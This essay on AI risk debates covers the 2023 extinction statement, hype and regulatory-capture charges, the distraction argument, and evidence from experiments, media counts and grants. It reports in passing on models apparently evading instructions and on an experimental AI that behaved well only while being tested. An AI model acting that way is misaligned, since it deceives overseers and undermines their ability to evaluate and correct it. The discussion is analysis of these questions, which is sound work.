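On 30 May Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre wrote in the preamble that it wanted to make it easier to voice such worries and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Common knowledge means that people who hold a view also know that the others hold it. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking like a crank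 could now point to Hinton and Bengio as signatories.

The statement's brevity made it easier to sign. The March pause letter had called for a moratorium, a regulator and several other measures, and some people signed it while disagreeing with most of the text. The new statement contained no proposal, no probability and no account of how extinction would happen. Lab executives who had not signed the pause letter could sign the statement without agreeing to stop anything.

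More than 350 people had signed the extinction statement by the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Other signatories include the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI, professors from Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. The leaders of Meta did not sign. The centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

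The press release also says it is "crucial" to address the harms people around the world already feel from AI, and Hendrycks mentioned misinformation and malicious use. As with the pause letter, this acknowledgement was in a document that fewer people would read than the statement itself.

Emily Bender responded on Twitter the same day. In a tweet quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she described "AI bros" shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy, bias and pollution of the information ecosystem. She wrote that people should "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask", a reference to the cartoon in which the ghost turns out to be a man with something to gain. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, who had also criticised the pause letter, called the statement a sleight of hand. Both accused the signatories of misdirection, a charge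 that could hold even if the risk of extinction was real.

Goudarzi asked why anyone would release, and keep improving, a technology they feared so much. She wrote that AI is not a tsunami and that its makers could stop. Hinton had told the Times, as quoted in Daily Times, that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. Amodei defends Anthropic with a more elaborate version of this argument, that a careful company at the front can pull the others towards safer habits. Neither answer is very comfortable. But Goudarzi's question is a reason to criticise the executives, not to doubt the warning, and it doesn't apply to a professor of epidemiology with no AI product to withdraw.

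### What the models can do

Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March 2023 that, for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy. Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated the argument in its report on the statement. Critics were still making it in the autumn of 2026. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power "criti-hype".

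The accusation of AI hype combines three claims: that the machines cannot do what the warnings assume, that the warnings make AI companies more valuable, and that they help those companies get convenient laws. Each could be true without the others, so a warning can be accurate and still be good advertising.

In 2023 it was reasonable to think that the feared abilities were imaginary. Goudarzi wrote that language models "aren't very good at innovating" and predict text from patterns without understanding it, a view that people often shortened to "autocomplete". Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind these models' design and ran the AI company Cohere, told the Associated Press that the fears relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination". In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus gave examples of the models' mistakes. One model produced the claim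 that two pounds of feathers weigh less than one pound of bricks. Another had learned that Tom Cruise was Mary Pfeiffer's son but could not infer that she was his mother.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produced most of the code at the big AI companies. He reported similar gains in biology, physics, mathematics, law and other fields.

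On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to protect privacy for decades. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. The cryptographers' reaction is better evidence than a chief executive's account of his own industry.

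"Autocomplete" was a fair description of how the models of 2023 mostly learned, which was by guessing the next piece of text. But it was wrong to treat that as a limit on what such systems could ever do. Developers have since added other kinds of training, and machines can now innovate and outdo experts at some hard intellectual work.

This doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction. To cause it, a system would have to pursue something incompatible with human survival, or work for people who did. It would also need the means to act, and everyone who tried to stop it would have to fail. An attack on encryption is evidence only of skill. Cryptographers can check whether the attack works, but they cannot check in the same way whether a model has the goals its makers intended. The same skill may help defenders. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part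 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against carelessly built ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI is difficult to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) mentions recent cases in which models appeared to evade human instructions. But this evidence falls far short of establishing a probability that everyone will die.

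In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned because he thought the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, then put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarised a conversation about both men among TechCrunch's editors. One editor, Anthony Ha, objected that Hubinger's figure was a subjective probability with no checkable calculation behind it.

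Ha's objection is sound, and better than Jones's objection that people have issued such warnings for years and none has come true. That record is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass unemployment by a given date. It is little evidence against the risk of extinction, because people can only look back on extinction warnings if none has come true.

### Warnings and the share price

Critics have a stronger case when they say that fear of AI has not hurt business. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) called the prospect of an apocalypse "surprisingly bullish", meaning good for prices. Kirsten Korosec, another TechCrunch editor, argued that nobody worries about losing control of a weak model, so each story about a system that breaks its restrictions also shows investors how advanced it is. She did not think the warnings were necessarily planned as marketing, and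 suspected that many of the researchers and executives were sincerely worried.

That autumn, Anthropic provided a rough test of the marketing charge. On 19 November it completed the largest stock market flotation on record, raising $81 billion. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares jumped on the news. An ordinary manufacturer that delayed its next product over safety would expect its shares to fall.

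It is hard to know how much of the rise came from the delay. A Chinese financial report, 金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026), put the rise at more than 15 percent, but added that the market was also expecting Anthropic's finding on encryption. That finding directly demonstrated what the models could do, and investors may have cared more about it than about Amodei's caution. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks.

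Executives may have later used warnings about AI to raise valuations, but they did not invent those warnings for profit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning about badly designed superintelligence years before any of today's leading labs existed, and Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" before he had his own company to promote.

Many of the people who signed the extinction statement also had little to sell. Bengio was the only one of the three prize-winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant. Hinton is a less clear example, because he had left Google but had money in Gomez's company, Cohere. Signing would have been a strange way to promote that investment, though, since Gomez was telling reporters that such fears were harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". The leaders of both Cohere and Meta declined to sign, which counts against the idea that warning of extinction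 was simply good advertising.

Still, the professors' independence does not show that the executives were sincere. Altman could have signed for commercial reasons while the climate scientist next to him on the list signed out of fear, and the professors' names would have made his look more respectable. People who give something up provide better evidence of sincerity. Ha made this point about Coxon, who made a professional sacrifice by resigning, whereas a chief executive makes no such sacrifice by writing an essay.

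The training delay should also be judged by what Anthropic gave up. Amodei wrote that it would give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, was less impressed. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown. Using its model, the group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. On LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining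 Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter, who was not answering that question, pointed out that the company was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety.

Anthropic's less noticed promise may matter more. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

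All of this is weak evidence of sincerity. It fits Amodei's description of Anthropic as a company that takes the danger seriously and intends to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reached a similar view two months before the IPO. He believed that Amodei had a conscience and meant what he said, but thought Amodei put commercial ambition ahead of his concern: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

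### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. In May 2023 the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz tweeted that it was unclear who funded the Center for AI Safety. He speculated that the campaign about AI's dangers might be connected to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this with Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote the laws.

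By 2026 the executives were asking for substantial restrictions on AI development. In his November essay, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and that government have the power to block training or release. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence.

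David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied on X that Amodei's plan was obviously "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that testing and assessment are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many small companies that customise models for businesses cannot.

Sacks repeats an old accusation, but he wants something different from most of the people who made it before him. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather discipline companies through product liability than make them seek approval, whereas Karpf wants tougher government enforcement. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, considers it as foolish to leave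 the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI as to say that no regulation is needed. Surprisingly, Sacks and Bender agree on liability, which she had endorsed for companies that deploy AI when she commented on the pause letter.

Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. How much this matters depends on which models a law covers. Amodei's proposals are mostly about frontier models, and a firm that adapts a small model to handle insurance claims does not train them. The waiting period would mainly bind the few companies with models strong enough to speed up AI research, including Anthropic. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if legislators applied the same duties to every model. Some may want to, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

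Karpf made a more specific version of the charge in September, arguing that each of Amodei's proposals happened to benefit Anthropic, which would like the government to impose on its rivals the tests it already runs. He also asked who would pay the embedded evaluators. He argued that if they earned a fraction of what the engineers beside them earned, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the industry matched those salaries, it would be paying its own inspectors. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

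When Karpf wrote this, Anthropic was offering to accept evaluators voluntarily, and he thought such monitoring would not work without government enforcement. The November essay calls for that enforcement, which meets part of Karpf's objection but gives Sacks more to object to, because he dislikes compulsory requirements. The question of the evaluators' pay remains open.

If the companies hoped that frightening people would bring them favourable laws, it had not worked by December 2026. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI company leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. Hinton told CNN, as The Daily Beast reported, that the technology lobby "would rather have no regulations" and seemed to have persuaded President Trump. This failure does not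 rule out an attempt at regulatory capture, but if Hinton is right, much of the industry was lobbying against regulation, which the warnings were supposed to bring about.

The proposals also have supporters with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success. Lifland's group sells no AI models, wants a longer waiting period than Amodei does, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But it supports his requirements for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators.

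## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction claim is that warnings about extinction could leave the people AI already harms with less help. This could happen even if the warnings are sincere and accurate, so the claim doesn't depend on why executives signed the extinction statement, which they may have done out of fear, for money or for both. The complaint became common after the pause letter and the extinction statement, but it is older than both. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu urged readers to recognise "the tangible costs that AI is imposing right now" and to stop worrying about evil superintelligence, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Emily Bender was still making the complaint to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab (2026).

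People who make the claim rarely specify what the warnings take away. It could be any of four things:

- public concern, if people who hear about extinction come to worry less about bias or lost jobs
- press coverage, if stories about rogue machines replace stories about wrongful arrests
- research money, if funders pay for AI safety with grants that would have gone to AI ethics
- lawmakers' time, if legislators prepare for superintelligence instead of regulating the software that landlords and police already use

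The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms can be true of committees even if it is false of voters. A voter can worry about both, but a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence cannot use that hearing for facial recognition.

Each version of the claim compares what present harms received with what they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction, so the growth of AI safety alone doesn't prove it. Häggström explains why with a simple model. If society has a fixed pool of attention for the consequences of AI, AI ethics loses whatever attention AI safety gains. But news about AI safety might also persuade people that the whole subject matters, which would enlarge the pool and bring some of the added attention to AI ethics. Häggström thinks only evidence can show which effect is larger.

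### Nature and Scientific American

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its main criticisms. Nature's editors compared warnings of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand, and wrote that the prospect of an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms" by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. They also thought a small group of executives and technologists dominated the discussion, and wanted consultations to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk.

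A *Nature* editorial upset AI safety advocates on Twitter, according to economist Tyler Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Nature on AGI risk* (2023). Cowen took their side because the editorial had dismissed AGI risk without engaging with it. His support was unexpected, since Häggström counts him among the accelerationists.

Alex Hanna, the research director of Timnit Gebru's institute, and Bender made a more detailed case that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They accused corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Their main example was the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to President Biden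 that summer. They called these toothless and criticised them for hinting at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real dangers.

Hanna and Bender's best point is that lawmakers let companies define the problem when they rely on company reports that outsiders can't check, whether or not AI could cause extinction. OpenAI, for example, had reported that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody outside the company could verify this without seeing the data. However, Hanna and Bender did not name a rule on housing or policing that failed because officials were focused on extinction. The voluntary commitments might have been just as weak if nobody had mentioned extinction.

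In July 2023, four researchers suggested in Noema magazine how the distraction might work. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up looking at the same thing. This is plausible and describes Twitter well, but it does not establish that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms rather than from sport or the war in Ukraine.

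Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows logically, so the argument succeeds if both premises are true.

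Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if the warnings did attract investment, some of it could pay for work on present harms. Co-author Risto Uuk is hardly neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but the gap in the evidence that he and his colleagues identify is real.

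### Do worries compete?

The blogger Scott Alexander answered Acemoglu's defenders two years before the Nature editorial, in the Astral Codex Ten post *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He asked why nobody argues that people should worry about police faking evidence instead of police brutality, or forget pandemic preparedness because people are dying of pneumonia now.

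Alexander borrowed two terms from economics. Goods are complements if having more of one makes people want more of the other, and substitutes if it makes them want less. Police brutality and faked evidence are probably complements, because learning about either makes people more suspicious of the police. Topics with nothing in common hardly affect each other. He found it odd that present and future AI risks would be almost the only substitutes "in the entire intellectual universe".

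He did find one other example, an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. He guessed that campaigners usually avoid attacking one another's funding unless they think the other cause is worthless. His guess fits Hanna and Bender, who regard the extinction scenarios as imaginary and so see no harm in dropping them.

Alexander's examples are good evidence of how people argue but weaker evidence of how attention shifts between issues. An editor might well cut a report on a small war to make room for one on a nuclear crisis, even though nobody campaigns for editors to do so.

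A December 2023 review, which Häggström cites as preliminary evidence on the distraction claim, used environmentalism as one of five indicators. The reviewer, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, was unconvinced by the argument that campaigners for birds and forests do not call climate change a distraction, because hardly any environmentalists care about habitats but not the climate. Air pollution is a better comparison, since it contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide and competes with climate change for attention. Its share of deaths fell over three decades in which concern about the climate grew, although not in the poorest countries. This is weak evidence, because the share might have fallen faster if nobody had worried about the climate.

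Alexander also argued that the two kinds of research can help each other. In a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, he largely agreed with a reader who said that fixing today's problems would teach people about later ones. He gave the example of an experimental AI that learned to recognise when researchers were testing it, behaved well during the test and then resumed its faulty behaviour. An auditor checking a lending program for discrimination has as much reason to worry about this kind of deception as someone who fears extinction.

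### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price criticized the *Nature* editorial on different grounds, first with Matthew Connelly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and then alone in "Big bang, low bar". The slogan means that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. Ignoring a real danger can do more harm than guarding against a false one, so the burden of proof should not be the same for both. Hospitals, for example, admit many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one is much worse.

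Price illustrated the principle with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had damaged the O-rings, rubber-like seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the boosters, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the engineers' bosses overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

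Price wanted a stricter standard for AI and suggested using that of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight. He treated this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is half a million times Price's limit, so the risk would still exceed it even if the researchers' estimate were far too high.

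The comparison has weaknesses, and Price admits some of them. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that people fear. Price replies that there were no large trials of the shuttle either, and that risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements. It is also unclear what corresponds to a flight for AI, and a risk of one in ten million per model is a very different standard from one in ten million per century.

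Another objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price accepts this as a general problem but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

Price's argument is a strong reply to Nature's advice to stop talking about extinction, but it does not show that the talk is harmless. A warning can be justified and still interrupt other important work, and "big bang, low bar" gives no guidance on how to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and an injustice that is certain. Price wanted people to work on both, as did Brauner and Chan (2023), whose TIME article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* accepted the danger of extinction but defended talking about present harms too.

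Häggström puts the underlying disagreement more bluntly. Meredith Whittaker had called the risk of extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, he says, there is a strong case for moving the resources elsewhere, but if she is wrong, trying to silence the warnings is misguided. Calling something a distraction means judging it less important, and counting grants or headlines can't settle whether it is.

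Häggström expected both sides to tell each other to be quiet, but found that almost all such calls came from AI ethics. AI safety researchers who complained to him usually objected to being called pernicious, and almost never to the ethicists' actual work. He also accuses Gebru and Émile Torres of cutting a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton in their TESCREAL paper. Hinton had called the threat from superior machines more serious than bias, but the paper omitted his addition that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". The omitted words show that Hinton ranked the two dangers without dismissing the smaller one. The fact that AI safety researchers seldom called for silence is weaker evidence of goodwill, since people whose cause is already in the headlines have little reason to ask others to make way.

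### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first version of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

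Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between the groups that read them.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of comparisons in the study, and researchers usually treat a result as significant if this value is below 0.05.

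| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, though only the first was significant. In Studies 1 and 3 the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but people did not become less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. In Study 3 all four groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

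The fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 is the awkward result. It was clearly significant before the adjustment and missed the usual threshold by 0.001 afterwards. It is also what the distraction claim predicts, since someone who has been thinking about extinction may find a biased hiring tool less serious by comparison. Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, at least among Americans. But Study 3 had no British participants, so there could still be an effect limited to Britain.

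Another finding is a reason for caution about the impact ratings in general. Participants in Study 3 thought that existential and immediate risks would have roughly equal impact if they occurred. Taken literally, this means that human extinction would have about as much impact as biased software. The scale may not have gone high enough for participants to rate extinction as worse, or they may not have pictured extinction at all.

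The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper is a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants in the experiment read the headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics worry about months of coverage. The ratings behind the main conclusion also let participants score everything highly, but a foundation with one grant to give or a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. An experiment on individual opinions cannot show what they will do.

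A much smaller survey, which asked 82 students about both kinds of risk, had a similar result. Students who had to think about AI safety first gave more support to solving problems in AI ethics. Concern about one kind of risk was modestly correlated (0.28) with concern about the other. In the abstract on BlueDot, the author concludes that the two causes are allies in public communication.

The December 2023 review used Google searches and Twitter followers as further signs of public interest. It compared searches for 14 topics, people and organisations before and after extinction became big news that spring, and found that searches rose for 11 of them. The increase could easily be due to ChatGPT, which made people curious about AI in general. The reviewer therefore tried to separate interest in extinction from general interest in AI, using a statistical model that assumed the two had no other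 shared causes, an assumption the reviewer admitted was false.

Ten of the 14 search terms showed no effect distinguishable from zero in the model. Greater interest in extinction was associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, but with fewer searches for "copyright" and "AI ethics". The effects were small, and most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI. Still, searches rose for critics and fell for subjects, as one would expect if the quarrel made people more curious about who was arguing and less curious about the harms.

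The follower counts have the same problem. AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast after the spring of 2023 as before, with sudden jumps for Bender, Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, who had all publicly criticised the extinction warnings or the pause letter. Their new followers may have come for that argument and read nothing about present harms such as those from parole scores.

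The simple claim that talk of extinction makes the public less worried about present harms is probably false. The best experiment found no consistent drop in that worry, and the data on searches and follower counts are too ambiguous to overturn that finding.

### Press coverage

In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists blamed reporters as well as technology leaders. They thought a few famous people were monopolising the global discussion of AI, and that reporters who asked for these people's predictions of disaster were doing the public a disservice.

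Talk of extinction does not appear to have monopolized news coverage of AI risks, judging by the available count of stories. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to find the articles that described negative effects and sort them by type of risk. The most common type was socioeconomic and environmental, which includes job losses and environmental damage. American outlets on the right wrote most about malicious uses of AI, while those on the left wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

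This is evidence against the strongest form of the complaint, because extinction did not displace every other topic. But Allaham and colleagues did not compare coverage before and after the spring of 2023, so they could not tell whether reports on bias would otherwise have been more common. They could also collect only 17.5 percent of the articles they had identified. Many of the rest were behind paywalls, and subscribers may read a different mix of stories. It is quite possible that extinction displaced some coverage of other topics, particularly on front pages in the weeks after a famous scientist's warning.

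### Research money

Alexander's argument is more convincing about money than about attention. He pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that AI safety's donors cared about existential risk and without AI would probably have funded work on pandemics or nuclear war, so their money was not part of a general fund for AI that a newspaper column could redirect to algorithmic bias.

Grants to AI ethics groups in 2023 broadly support him. The December 2023 review looked at two foundations that had funded such groups for years. In August 2023, after the wave of publicity about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It also gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. The MacArthur Foundation increased its support for a third group, AI for the People,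 from $200,000 to $350,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms but gave no deadline.

These figures cover only three recipients, and one of them, DAIR, received less than before. MacArthur had given DAIR $1 million in 2021, but the review lists no new grant from it in 2023, so DAIR's new awards from the two foundations fell from $2 million to $1.1 million. MacArthur might have renewed its grant later. It may also have made its other 2023 awards before the publicity, and foundations can take a year or more to change direction. Still, a sudden collapse in funding for AI ethics would probably have been visible by the end of 2023, and there is no sign of one.

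Alexander was writing in 2021, when private donors paid for most AI safety research. But both fields can apply for the same government grants and university posts. Bender and the Future of Life Institute had already disagreed about which fields should get public money, so the two sides were competing for it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German foundation close to the liberal FDP, argues that effective altruist money has influenced the research agenda. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, in which safety overtook ethics between 2020 and 2025, fits that view. But ethics could still have been growing when safety overtook it, and the count does not show whether anyone switched fields.

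The claim that talk of extinction draws money away from work on present harms has little support in the case of private philanthropy. It remains an open question for public research budgets, and becomes more plausible the more governments spend on AI safety.

### Lawmakers' time

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of very powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive, which is great to see".

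The December 2023 review treated the order and a series of bipartisan bills in Congress between June and November as its best evidence. The bills covered privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and liability for AI content, so legislators had clearly not forgotten present harms. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. The order was also imperfect evidence, because it might have been stronger on discrimination if its drafters had not also been thinking about catastrophe, and because President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

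The clearest evidence on the other side comes from international politics. At Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023, most of the sessions on risk were about catastrophic dangers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in *AI going rogue* that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction statement's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission made Yoshua Bengio chair of one of the groups drafting its code of practice for AI companies. Extinction was certainly on the agenda, but it is harder to say whether it displaced anything else, because the EU was also completing its AI Act, which both communities wanted. Some members of the European Parliament, though sceptical about extinction, had written their own version of the pause letter, and their letter may have helped to speed up the Act.

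The Friedrich Naumann Foundation calls California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, perhaps the best example of effective altruism's influence on politics. The bill would be evidence of distraction only if legislators dropped, weakened or delayed a measure on bias or surveillance because they were working on SB 1047.

The foundation also notes that the summit series changed its name, from a "Safety" summit in Britain to an "Action" summit in Paris in 2025, and attributes the change to a backlash against warnings that had not come true. If extinction had been taking up politicians' time, they should have had more time for discrimination and labour conditions once it fell from favour. Checking whether they did would be a better test than anything from 2023. The autumn of 2026 does not provide a clean test, because extinction was back in the news and Washington was not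 passing AI laws on either set of concerns.

When Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, Narayanan, a prominent critic, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He separated the effect on individual opinion, which the study measured, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for laws. He thought the fear about coalitions had not come true either, because the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together.

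Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* makes a similar case. It points out that both communities want some regulation and often support the same proposals, and suggests that encouraging them to fight is a good way to prevent any from passing. It cites Senator Todd Young, who had become more comfortable with the steps already taken as people learned more about AI models, and attributes much of that learning to closed-door meetings with lobbyists. If that is right, the industry took more of lawmakers' time from advocates for people harmed by AI than those worried about extinction did. Nobody has measured how much time either group took, but the lobbyists at least had a reason to want lawmakers not to act on present harms.

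## The Bletchley summit and the arrival of a third camp, 2023 to 2024

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government brought ministers, company executives and researchers to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. Ethics researchers and safety advocates had mostly argued in tweets and open letters, but their quarrel was now partly about who got access to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Two weeks later, a boardroom fight at OpenAI drew attention to the accelerationists, who opposed both groups.

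### The agenda and the guest list

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention of any harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm, to individuals as well as nations. Most AI ethics researchers could have accepted that definition. The government then narrowed the summit mainly to "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and to two dangers: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems.

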